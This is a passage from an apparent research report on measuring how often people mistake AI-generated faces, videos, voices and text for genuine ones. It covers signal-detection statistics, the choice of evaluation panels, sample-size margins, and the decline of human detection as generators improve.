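American and Chinese participants were similarly accurate but differed widely in how readily they accepted faces as human. Americans rated 78% of the AI faces and 74% of the real faces as human, while Chinese participants rated 61% of each as human. If "unsure" answers count as not accepting a face, these rates give a sensitivity (d') of about −0.1 for the Americans and zero for the Chinese participants, with criteria (c) of 0.71 and 0.28. Neither group could tell AI faces from real ones, and the 17-point gap in the share of AI faces rated human came almost entirely from the criterion. An evaluator who looked only at the AI faces would miss this and conclude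 that Americans were much easier to fool.

Personal traits had a similar effect. People who generally trusted others more did better on human-made items and worse on machine-made ones. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking showed the reverse. A change in the criterion would produce both patterns.

Age mattered mainly for the German voices, where predicted accuracy fell from 69% in the youngest group to 51% in the oldest. Good hearing or long experience with computers doesn't help when nobody can hear a difference between real and fake voices, so a panel's age mix may matter more for mediocre fakes than for excellent ones.

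### How much skill varies

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each person rate far more items, which makes individual scores more informative. In one study, 2,203 students each rated 100 real faces and 100 made with StyleGAN2. In another, 1,901 students each rated 35 real videos and 35 deepfakes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public collection of mostly face-swapped clips. The researchers calculated an area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each student.

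The average AUC was 0.53 for faces, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.67 for videos. Individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92 for faces and from 0.35 to 0.98 for videos. Luck explains only part of this variation. With 100 faces of each kind, the standard deviation of scores would be about 0.04 if everyone guessed, but it was 0.08. For videos, the figures were about 0.07 and 0.11. The student who scored 0.31 was more than four standard deviations below the score expected from guessing, so must have consistently found the AI faces more real than the photographs.

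Predicting who would do well was much harder. None of the psychological measures predicted skill at judging faces. For videos, students did slightly better if they reasoned more analytically, used more technology and were in a less positive mood. The full statistical model explained about 10% of the variation in scores, but the effect sizes for these three traits add up to less than 2%. Much of the rest of that 10% presumably came from age, gender and whether the video had sound, which were also in the model. A questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to find skilled judges.

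In a short test, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025, *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*) showed 250 adults 75 pairs of faces, each pair for about a second and a half, and asked which face was real. They found stable differences between people. A general ability to tell similar-looking objects apart predicted performance better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI did. The AI faces came from an early version of StyleGAN, and the researchers kept pairs on which performance correlated with performance on the rest of the test, so a random set of fakes would probably separate people less clearly. Because participants always chose between two faces, the better judges must have been more sensitive to the difference rather than readier to say "fake".

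Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also compared people with detection programs. A program did better on faces, scoring 97% against 49% for people, but people did better on videos, scoring 63% against 49% for the better of two programs. That program, which had not been trained on this collection of videos, flagged 83% of the deepfakes but also 86% of the genuine videos.

### When viewers have different evidence

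Some differences between judges, such as differences in hearing, are unrelated to skill or trust. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 31 hearing people, 15 hard-of-hearing people, 17 deaf people and 17 users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. Each participant judged 15 genuine and 15 fake short clips of people talking. The researchers altered only the voice in two of the fakes, only the picture in four, and both in nine. They used open-source tools from early 2025, including HierSpeech++ and Seed-VC for voices, InSwapper for faces and SyncTalk for lip movements.

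Hearing participants had a d' of 2.35 and a criterion of 0.04. The other three groups together had a d' of 1.47 and a criterion of −0.20, so they were less sensitive and more inclined to call a clip fake. They caught nearly as many fakes (82.5% against 87.1%) but wrongly rejected 29.7% of the genuine clips, compared with 11.2%. A test that contained only fakes would not have shown most of this difference.

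The results for fakes with only an altered voice were very different.

| Group | Voice-only fakes caught | Fakes with altered voice and picture caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 90.3% | 87.1% |
| Hard of hearing | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Cochlear implant users | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Deaf | 41.2% | 85.0% |

Deaf participants accepted 58.8% of the voice-only fakes and 66.7% of the genuine clips, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had almost no evidence that these fakes were fake, because the picture was genuine and they could not inspect the voice. Their 41.2% rejection rate for the fakes comes from only 34 judgements, with a 95% interval of 26% to 58%, but even the top of that range is far below the hearing group's rate. The clips also had no captions, which many deaf viewers would normally use. Captions would have conveyed the false words without the sound that might have exposed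 them.

The 80 participants together caught 77.5% of the voice-only fakes, but this average does not represent either the hearing or the deaf participants. A panel that matched the general population would include so few deaf people that they would barely affect its average. The deaf participants' mistake was also reasonable, because someone who takes ordinary care can use only the evidence available to them, and looking more closely at the picture would not have helped.

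### Experts on AI writing

Judges' experience with language models can greatly affect how well they recognise AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Four rarely or never used language models for writing, and the other five often used them for work such as editing and copywriting.

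The four non-experts caught 56.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones. The five experts caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.1 for the non-experts and 3.3 for the experts. The criteria were fairly close to zero in both groups, so nearly all of the experts' advantage was in sensitivity.

The written explanations help show why the judges differed. Non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and often attributed neutral prose to a machine. Experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true.

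The experts then judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, and articles by o1-pro, OpenAI's reasoning model. For the final batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the experts used and told it to avoid them. The majority verdict of the five experts was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

That result is the majority vote of five experts. Individually, the experts identified an average of about 87% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 6% of the human ones as AI. One expert had identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but identified only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those written to avoid the clues. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both often. The drop did not show in the majority vote because the other four experts relied on different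 clues.

The study shows that such experts exist. The researchers found one excellent judge among their first five recruits and then looked for four more people with a similar background. Nine people are too few to show how common the skill is among frequent users, or whether using the models produced it.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) looked for the upper limit of human ability to detect AI-written text in nine languages. Their 19 judges were native speakers who studied or worked with language models, and the texts came from 11 models, including GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama. Average accuracy was 87.6%. It was close to 100% for Chinese questions and answers and for Russian news, but only 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% for Arabic tweets.

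Most of these tests showed a human text and a machine text side by side, which makes the task easier. They measure how well judges can tell the two apart, but not how readily judges call a text machine-written. Someone who scores 87.6% on pairs would score about 79% on single texts. Many of the results also depend on a single judge. One student judged all 900 Arabic tweets, and took GPT-4o's tweets in Levantine dialect for human more often than the human ones, recognising only 14.7% of the model's tweets as machine-written while accepting 69.3% of the human tweets as human.

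Both studies used models that developers have since replaced several times. The expert who failed on o1-pro shows how quickly a reliable clue can become misleading, so evaluators should retest expert judges on each new model.

### Super-recognisers and five minutes of training

People with an exceptional memory for faces, known as super-recognisers, have a small advantage over other people in judging AI portraits. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, describes research from two Australian universities in which realistic AI faces fooled even super-recognisers. According to Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average*, the groups' performance overlapped considerably, and some ordinary participants did better than some super-recognisers.

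*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether brief training helps. The fake faces came from StyleGAN3. Some participants first spent about five minutes looking at examples of common faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practising on 10 faces with feedback. Other participants took the test without training, so the study compares separate groups rather than the same people before and after training.

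| Group | Training | AI faces caught | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | None | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers | Five minutes | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Ordinary participants | None | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary participants | Five minutes | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Untrained ordinary participants had a negative d', meaning AI faces looked more real to them than photographs did. Training raised their hit rate by 20 points but brought their d' only up to chance, so they still could not tell AI faces from photographs.

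Training changed both sensitivity and criterion. Based on the group averages, greater suspicion accounted for about three-fifths of the ordinary participants' improvement in catching fakes and about half of the super-recognisers' improvement. A second experiment confirmed that some of the gain was in sensitivity. Participants saw a real and a synthetic face together and picked the synthetic one, so general suspicion could not help. Trained super-recognisers scored 64%, compared with 54% for untrained ones, and trained ordinary participants scored 48%, compared with 42% for untrained ones.

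A longer course produced much larger gains. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (June 2026), Dawel, George and colleagues trained people to attend to their overall impression of a face instead of looking for faults. Yildirim (2026) describes the procedure in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. The 45 participants worked through six blocks of 96 trials, in which they learned whether each face was real or AI-generated and rated it on qualities such as symmetry, attractiveness and memorability. AI faces tended to seem more symmetrical and attractive, and real faces more expressive and distinctive.

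All 45 participants improved on new faces, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants were almost perfect. Results from a separate group who took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain, and an online replication also succeeded. If "accuracy" covers real and AI faces equally, sensitivity must have risen, because moving the cut-off for calling a face AI cannot take someone from near chance to near-perfect accuracy. If it covers only AI faces, part of the average gain could have come from greater suspicion, as it did in the five-minute course.

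The larger open question is whether the training works for other generators. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says the team still has to find this out, along with how to make the training last. ANU's article of the same title (2026) identifies the faces it pictures as products of StyleGAN3. Participants saw 576 labelled trials and may have learned what one family of generators tends to produce.

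An evaluator who wants skilled judges should test them on items of known origin, because confidence is a poor guide to skill. In Russell's study, non-experts rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 while doing little better than guessing, and experts rated theirs at 4.39. In Dawel's study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after training. But a panel selected or trained for skill doesn't show how an ordinary audience would react. Such a panel would suit an evaluation of a fake aimed at bank staff who have all taken the same course, but it would understate the danger to customers who have not.

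### Measuring disagreement

Reports on panels often include a measure of how much the judges agreed. Simple percentages can be misleading here. If two judges each call 90% of items genuine, they will agree on 82% of items even if they answer at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

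If the two judges agree on 91% of items and would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the judges agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

When a large panel gives yes-or-no answers, the kappa of a typical pair of judges depends on how much the share of judges misled varies from fake to fake. It equals the variance of that share divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average share. If a generator's fakes mislead 25% of judges on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between fakes, kappa is 0.0225 / 0.1875, or 0.12, which is poor by most textbook standards.

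When a panel represents an audience, a kappa that low may reflect real disagreement among the people in that audience, whereas in many other labelling tasks it would suggest vague instructions or careless workers. If an advertisement misleads a quarter of its viewers, two randomly chosen viewers will often disagree about it. An evaluator who kept retraining the judges until they agreed would no longer be measuring how many people it misleads. High agreement doesn't prove that judges are right, since a very good fake can fool nearly all of them.

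Taking a majority vote has the same limitation. It improves accuracy when most judges do better than chance and make different mistakes, as Russell's experts did. Majority votes were also more accurate than individuals in the deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues. But voting lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong. If 25 judges each independently detected 31% of AI faces, as Gray's untrained participants did, a majority vote would detect only about 2%.

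### Many judges, few fakes

A panel's average varies for two main reasons. Another group of judges might be more trusting, and another set of fakes might be more convincing. If every judge sees every fake, the uncertainty in the average misled share is roughly:

variance of the average = V(judges)/J + V(fakes)/N + V(remainder)/(J × N)

J is the number of judges and N is the number of fakes. Adding judges shrinks the first and last terms but does not change V(fakes)/N. The table assumes an average misled share of 25%, and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points both between judges and between fakes.

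| Judges | Fakes | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | ±10.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | ±9.4 points |
| 100 | 40 | ±5.6 points |
| 100 | 100 | ±4.2 points |

Recruiting 900 more judges barely reduces the margin of error, while making 30 more fakes nearly halves it. Frank's survey had thousands of participants but only 16 AI faces. If those faces varied by the same amount, they alone would leave a margin of about 7 points on any claim about StyleGAN2 faces in general. The variation can be large. In Gray's single-face test, trained super-recognisers had a hit rate more than 20 points higher than untrained ones on 45 of the 80 synthetic faces, but a lower one on three.

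Pasternak and colleagues handled the problem better by using 300 clips, with each participant seeing 30 of them, and by fitting mixed models.

The number of fakes matters less if the evaluator wants a verdict on one particular output, such as an advertisement that is already in circulation. The main statistical uncertainty then comes from the judges. For a misled share p and n judges, the 95% margin is about:

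1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 25% of 100 judges are misled, the margin of error is ±8.5 points, a range of 16.5% to 33.5%. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would take about 800 judges. If only ten of the 100 judges are over 75 years old, the margin for that group is about ±27 points, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes. A group whose results matter therefore needs its own sample.

This uncertainty can change a legal conclusion. If 12 of 100 viewers believe that a synthetic doctor is real, the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 20%. That range includes both the 10% and the 15% that an American appeals court has accepted as enough for deception. The range is calculated with the Wilson method, which works better than the simple formula for small shares.

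The formula also assumes that the judges are a random sample of the relevant audience. Pehlivanoglu's 2,203 students, whose mean age was under 20, gave a very precise average for undergraduates at one American university. Testing more of these students would not show how older adults would react.

### A fake scan before three panels

Suppose someone generates a chest scan that appears to show a tumour and posts it online to raise money for treatment. In a hypothetical test, 80 of 100 members of the public and 85 of 100 people who regularly give to such appeals believe the scan is genuine, but only 2 of 20 radiologists do. Is the scan misleading?

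A panel of the general public is easy to recruit, and other evaluators can use a similar panel to compare different systems. It also suits an appeal for money that anyone might see. However, it includes people who would never give money to a stranger, and its average can hide the judgments of a group with less evidence, such as deaf viewers who cannot hear that a voice has been altered. Some lay people may also have no real opinion about whether a scan is genuine. The problem is worse with forged company accounts, because someone who has never read a balance sheet may call the accounts genuine merely because they contain columns of figures.

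Radiologists are more likely than donors to know what a real scan looks like. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite research by Hartung and others in which people with experience of microscopic tissue images were better at recognising artificial ones. Specialists can also explain what is wrong with the scan and whether the fault would matter to a diagnosis. If they accept the scan too, nobody could fairly blame a donor for doing the same. But donors have no radiologist to consult, so a specialist's rejection doesn't protect them. A test that relied on specialists could give a misled share of 10% for a scan that fools more than four in five of the people it is meant to persuade. Specialists are also expensive, and with only 20 of them the plausible range runs from 3% to 30%. The 10% may also understate how often radiologists would be misled at work, where they look for disease and seldom consider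 whether a scan is authentic.

The donors are the people whose money is at stake, and the FTC's rule on targeted groups also supports using them as judges. But a panel of donors requires the evaluator to predict who will see the scan, and images spread beyond their intended audience. A developer who wanted a good result could also claim that its medical image generator is only for professionals and test it only on them.

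Even so, the target audience is the best choice for deciding whether the scan misleads, with specialists advising on what is false and why it matters. The right panel therefore depends on how the scan is used. If the same scan supports an insurance claim that the insurer's own doctors will review, those doctors are the target audience, and the relevant result is that 2 out of 20 radiologists were misled. The evaluator should name the audience before anyone sees the answers. The panels' misled shares were 10%, 80% and 85%, so an evaluator who chose the panel afterwards would in effect be choosing the verdict.

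## Falling detection as generators improve

A panel's result goes out of date even when the evaluator chooses the right audience, because newer generators leave fewer faults for people to notice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has compared how well people detect images from older and newer models. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

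The title describes 54% as "close to chance", which is correct if 54% is the share of all answers that were right in a test with equal numbers of real and AI images. But the wording refers only to AI images, which suggests a hit rate, and the headline figures do not include how often people called real photographs AI. If people also called 54% of the real photographs AI, their sensitivity (d') was zero. If they called only 20% of them AI, d' was about 0.94, and they would have been right about 67% of the time on a balanced set.

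In *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), 33 high-school art students judged six human-made and six AI-generated artworks. They recognised exactly half of the AI works, which Razak calls equivalent to random guessing. But they were right 59.8% of the time overall, so they must have recognised about 70% of the human works and mistaken about 30% for AI. That gives a d' of about 0.5, which is poor but better than chance.

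The fall from 71% to 54% is safer evidence than either figure alone. If the figures are hit rates, and the same people judged old and new images mixed with the same photographs, then both figures share one false-alarm rate, which cancels out when the two values of d' are subtracted. In that case sensitivity (d') fell by about 0.45, whatever the false-alarm rate was. If the figures are overall accuracies from unbiased judges, d' fell further, from about 1.1 to 0.2.

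Conjointly (2025), a survey company, also reported that accuracy had fallen to chance after testing consumers in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. In the last test, described in *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, 301 US adults saw six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many were still confident that they could tell the difference. Six images are too few to rate a generator. If the share of people fooled varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, sampling only six images gives a margin of error of about 12 points.

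### What pooled averages leave out

Reviews that combine many studies cover far more people, but they are less useful for measuring change. Diel and colleagues, in *As good as chance*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They last searched the literature in October 2024, so their averages don't cover the newest models in Epoch AI's comparison.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval |
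|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, so the pooled data cannot rule out guessing. But the interval for audio can't rule out 80% accuracy either, so the intervals don't establish Diel and colleagues' conclusion that detection is consistently at chance level.

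A later meta-analysis found almost the same average accuracy but reached the opposite conclusion, that accuracy was above chance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%. Participants were right more often about real faces than about fake ones. Results varied a great deal between studies, so 56.1% is a poor prediction for any particular set of faces.

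Neither average can show a trend, because each mixes generators of different ages. If half the studies in a review used images that people detect 71% of the time and half used images that they detect 54% of the time, the average would be 62.5%, which matches neither group. Stockner and colleagues found that accuracy depended on factors including publication year, but sorting studies by year only partly solves the problem, because a recent paper may test an old generator. Pehlivanoglu's 2026 study, for example, used faces from StyleGAN2, which dates from about 2020.

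Researchers also tend to choose the most convincing fakes they can find, and *As good as chance* included only studies of high-quality deepfakes. If every study uses fakes that were hard to detect at the time, detection rates may stay roughly constant even as ordinary output becomes much more realistic.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, avoided much of the age problem by reviewing only studies published in 2025 and 2026. He found 30 and did not pool them because they differed so much. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. Six others, with 916 participants in total, found that people could. Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable at detecting AI content.

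The statistical evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Ramos calculated each study's interval as if every judge had made one judgement, however many items they saw. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical-therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval for their average of 98% runs from about 33% to 100%, so even this result doesn't count as better than chance. Only eight of the review's 34 accuracy estimates were clearly above 50% by this method. Analysing the individual answers, for example with a mixed model, would probably have put more of the estimates clearly above 50%.

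### The choice of images

Factors other than the generator's age, such as an image's subject, also affect detection. Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz showed people 15 images, randomly selected, according to TechSpot, from stock-photo libraries and various AI models. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people and found that 62% were correct. People did best with portraits and worst with natural and urban landscapes.

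For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues at Northwestern University collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 visitors to a public website. In the main phase, between February and June 2024, visitors judged 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. These rates give a d' of about 1.35 and almost no bias toward either answer.

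Close-up portraits were the most difficult AI images to detect. Participants detected 72.7% of them, compared with 77.2% of full-length figures. A portrait usually has a blurred background, a simple pose and no visible hands or feet, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Microsoft result, because Kamali and colleagues tested only images of people, not landscapes. An evaluator who tested portraits one year and landscapes the next could mistake the change of subject for progress in the generator.

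Accuracy also depended on how long people could view an image, which the researchers limited at random. After one second, people correctly identified 72% of both the AI images and the photographs. After five seconds, they identified 77% of both, and after 20 seconds they caught 82% of the AI images but did no better on photographs. A longer look helped them find faults such as a tennis racket with slack strings or a backpack strap that merged into a jacket. In one case, detection rose from 27% after one second to 70% after 20.

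Human selection had an even larger effect on some images. The team had made more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not immediately look artificial. To measure this effect, the researchers reran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images and kept every new image. The originals were harder to detect than 84% of the 482 new images. For one prompt, people had detected the chosen image 37% of the time. They detected the most convincing of its 12 replacements 42% of the time, the middle one 59% and the least convincing one 83%.

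A generator therefore does not have a single detection rate. A fraudster can make a hundred pictures and use the best, so an evaluation of fraud should let someone choose the images as a fraudster would. An evaluation of what ordinary users produce should sample outputs at random. Researchers comparing two generators, or two years, need to use the same selection rule for both. The Northwestern analysis also left out any image that more than 90% of viewers identified correctly, which removed 68 AI images but only four photographs. The 76% hit rate therefore understates the share of the original 450 AI images that viewers would have caught.

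### Where people still do well

The decline in image detection does not extend to every kind of fake. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers swapped the faces using five publicly available tools. A separate group of 100 people each judged 60 clips from a pool of 500 genuine and 500 fake ones, and were right 78.4% of the time on average.

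Automated detectors did far worse. The team trained 95 versions of them on other collections of deepfakes, and they averaged 53.7% accuracy on the home videos. On a more standard collection of YouTube clips, the detectors reached 61.0% and people 74.3%. People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by flagging genuine videos. Home recordings often have shaky cameras, odd angles and partly hidden faces, which are rare in the material that developers use to train detectors.

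*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) tested whether 195 adults aged 21 to 40 could tell deepfakes of public figures from genuine videos. Participants were right in 282 of 390 judgments of deepfakes and wrongly rejected genuine videos in 82 of 390. That gives a hit rate of 72%, a false-alarm rate of 21% and a d' of about 1.4, close to the Northwestern figure for images from 2024. The researchers used only ten deepfakes, collected from public sites such as YouTube, so different examples could have given quite different results.

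Both experiments are recent, but their fakes are recordings of real people with altered faces or lip movements. The experiments don't show how well people detect videos generated entirely from a written prompt. Detection rates may have dropped for these videos, as they have for images, but an evaluator would need a separate test to find out.

Synthetic voices also seem easier to detect than synthetic images, at least in the few recent studies. Accuracy was clearly above 50% in all three voice studies in Ramos's review. In the newest, by Yoon, Oh and Kent, 36 native Korean speakers classified 75.4% of the voices correctly. Voice clones could still do harm. Another of the three studies, by Lavan and colleagues, found conditions in which listeners could not accurately tell clones from real recordings. Listeners in experiments also hear clean samples and know that some voices are synthetic, unlike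 someone who answers a short call on a bad line.

Text is harder, and only two of Ramos's 24 estimates for it were clearly above chance. Trainee teachers who judged student essays were right 49.9% of the time, and experienced surgeons who reviewed full academic manuscripts were right 54% of the time. One of the two clear successes came from Szabó and colleagues, who found that 576 Hungarian readers could tell whether a person or an AI had written a short narrative 66% of the time. The other came from Kober and colleagues, who studied conversations with 21 women. Accuracy was 85% when participants knew in advance that they might be talking to a chatbot and 52% when they did not. The sample is tiny, but the 33-point difference is nearly twice the fall that Epoch AI found between early Midjourney and current models. Researchers therefore can't infer a trend by comparing two panels if only one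 was warned.

### Worse than guessing

Some studies report results below chance, which can mean two very different things. The less interesting one is a hit rate under 50%. Alkhofi, whose study Ramos includes, estimated that English instructors at a university had a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation, and compared this with the 50% expected from guessing. But someone who says "machine" at random 28% of the time will also catch 28% of machine translations. Unless we know how often the instructors mistook human translations for machine ones, their low hit rate could reflect a reluctance to accuse rather than a systematic tendency to confuse the two.

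A similar problem affects a figure in *As good as chance*, which interprets an odds ratio of 0.64 as a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. The 39% comes from 0.64/1.64, a calculation that converts odds into a probability, but an odds ratio compares two sets of odds. This one probably compares the odds of a correct answer on fakes with the odds on genuine items. If so, people who recognised 61% of genuine items and 50% of fakes would produce exactly this ratio. They would be slightly better than chance, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%, the same as the pooled average, and inclined to judge items genuine.

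A negative d' means that people take fakes for real more often than they take real items for real. The ordinary participants in Gray's training study had a d' of −0.49 before training. They accepted 69% of the AI faces as real, but only about half of the photographs, judging from the group averages. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged white AI faces to be human more often than real white faces.

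Guessing can't produce this result, so people must be using a real difference between the faces and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that generators build a face from patterns shared by many faces, so generated faces tend towards the average and lack the small irregularities of real ones. Viewers who expect a fake to look strange will find real faces stranger, because real people have uneven eyes and unusual chins.

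If Gray's untrained participants had reversed every answer, their d' would have been +0.49, enough for about 60% accuracy with a neutral cut-off. They could therefore perceive differences between AI and real faces, which helps explain why training that directs attention to a face's overall qualities can restore detection. It also means that a negative d' may not last. Once enough people learn that AI faces look too regular, the same images could become easy to spot, and people might start to doubt real photographs of faces with very regular features.

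### When every generator fails

Suppose an evaluator sets a fixed limit and calls a generator's output misleading if more than 25% of a panel takes it for real. The panel accepts 70% of genuine photographs. The table shows how many fakes the panel would accept as generators improve, if the panel's criterion for judging an image real stays the same.

| Sensitivity (d') to the generator's fakes | Fakes accepted | Result with a 25% limit |
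|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7% | Within the limit |
| 1.5 | 16% | Within the limit |
| 1.0 | 32% | Misleading |
| 0.5 | 51% | Misleading |
| 0.2 | 63% | Misleading |
| 0 | 70% | Misleading |

When generators have d' values from 1.0 to 2.0, the limit separates the more deceptive from the less deceptive. Once all of them fall below about 1.2, every generator's misled share exceeds the limit, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Raising the limit helps only temporarily. At a d' of zero, the panel judges fakes exactly as it judges photographs, so the misled share is 70% and will go no higher unless fakes begin to look more real than photographs. That ceiling is only 19 points above the misled share for a generator with a d' of 0.5, and each score has a margin of error of nearly six points when a panel of 100 people judges 40 fakes.

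A test that every system fails cannot help a developer choose between two versions of a model, or help a regulator decide which of ten systems needs attention first. The constant result is still correct, because if people cannot tell any system's pictures from photographs, all those pictures can mislead someone about their origin. For a rule that requires labels on anything that falsely appears authentic, the practical answer may be to label everything.

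### From appearance to source

Better fakes also change what a careful person should do. When d' is zero, an item's appearance gives no evidence of whether it is real, so the best decision depends only on the base rate, which varies with the item's source, and on how serious each kind of mistake would be. A reasonable observer would therefore pay less attention to fingers and shadows, and more to who posted the picture, whether anyone else has reported the event, and whether the file has a reliable record of its origin and later changes.

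A panel that sees only pictures on a white background cannot do any of this. An evaluator could instead show the same fake to three groups, with one seeing it on an anonymous account, another on an account that imitates a broadcaster, and the third with a visible AI label. Differences between the groups would measure how much the source contributes to belief. They would also show that a generator's realism is only part of the risk, because the number of people a picture convinces may depend heavily on where it appears.

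Checking the source has limits. Watermarks and other technical signals can help, but Kamali and colleagues warn that cropping, compression and other small edits can defeat them, so a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is genuine. Background knowledge can also mislead. In Chen and Goh's experiment, people who relied on visual clues and their own knowledge, but not on sound, were right in 95% of 39 judgements about deepfakes and only 50% of 18 judgements about genuine videos. The samples are small and participants chose their own strategy, but the results suggest that part of their apparent success with deepfakes came from suspecting videos in general.

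It could also be unfair for the law to expect people to distrust every unsourced image. A realistic fake would then count as less misleading as such fakes became more common, which would benefit the companies and fraudsters who made them common. Russell (2026), in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, describes misinformation as a systemic problem and reports research on the harms of leaving individuals to handle it with constant scepticism. One of these harms is that genuine evidence becomes easier to dismiss. Kamali and colleagues note that a politician has already dismissed an authentic photograph of an opponent as AI-generated.

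Ordinary care should include the checks that a setting makes easy, such as reading the account name or a label beside the image, but it shouldn't require forensic analysis of every photograph. A panel can measure how much checking people actually do, provided its members have the same opportunities to check as the real audience.

### Keeping results comparable

The simplest response to falling detection is for evaluators to state which audience and year the limit applies to, and to review it regularly. This prevents a limit designed for the fakes of 2023 from being applied to those of 2027, but the same output could then pass one year and fail the next. Repeatedly raising the limit because fakes have improved would be worse, since it would treat a growing amount of deception as normal. A limit tied to a particular year is more useful for ranking current systems than for deciding how much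 deception is acceptable.

To check whether the generators or the judges have changed, the evaluator can show every new panel the same older fakes and genuine items, mixed with the new outputs. Dating the limit doesn't reveal which has changed. Suppose a 2024 panel accepted 30% of one generator's images, and a 2026 panel accepts 46% of its successor's. If both panels accepted 29% of the old fakes and equal shares of the genuine photographs, the newer generator is probably more convincing. If the 2026 panel also accepted 45% of the old fakes, it may simply be more trusting, and the evaluator can use its answers on the photographs to help check this.

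The fakes in a reference set become easier to detect over time, however, as people learn to recognize patterns typical of older generators. Some images also become familiar. Participants in the Northwestern experiment said they had seen the image before in about 2% of answers, most often a photograph of Martin Luther King Jr. The evaluator has to keep the set private because developers could otherwise train their systems on it, but outsiders then can't check whether the items were chosen fairly. The reference set also takes up the panel's time. If each person judges 60 items and 30 belong to the reference set, only half the session is left for the systems under test.

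Evaluators can also replace the fixed limit with the difference between the panel's acceptance rates for fakes and for genuine items. This corrects for general suspicion, but it can't rank generators that have all reached a difference of zero. If acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 15 points among both fakes and photographs, showing that the two groups' rates are within five points of each other would also take about 70 of each, even before allowing for differences between judges.

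The most far-reaching change is to ask people what they believe after seeing an item, instead of where they think it came from. After showing a synthetic video of a mayor announcing that a bridge has closed, the evaluator would ask viewers whether the bridge is open. Two generators with equally realistic images could still produce different results, for instance because one adds a visible label or refuses to imitate real officials. Asking about beliefs also suits cases in which origin matters little. Ramos argues that admissions staff should value a personal statement only for verifiable information about the applicant, since polished writing was a poor sign of suitability long before chatbots.

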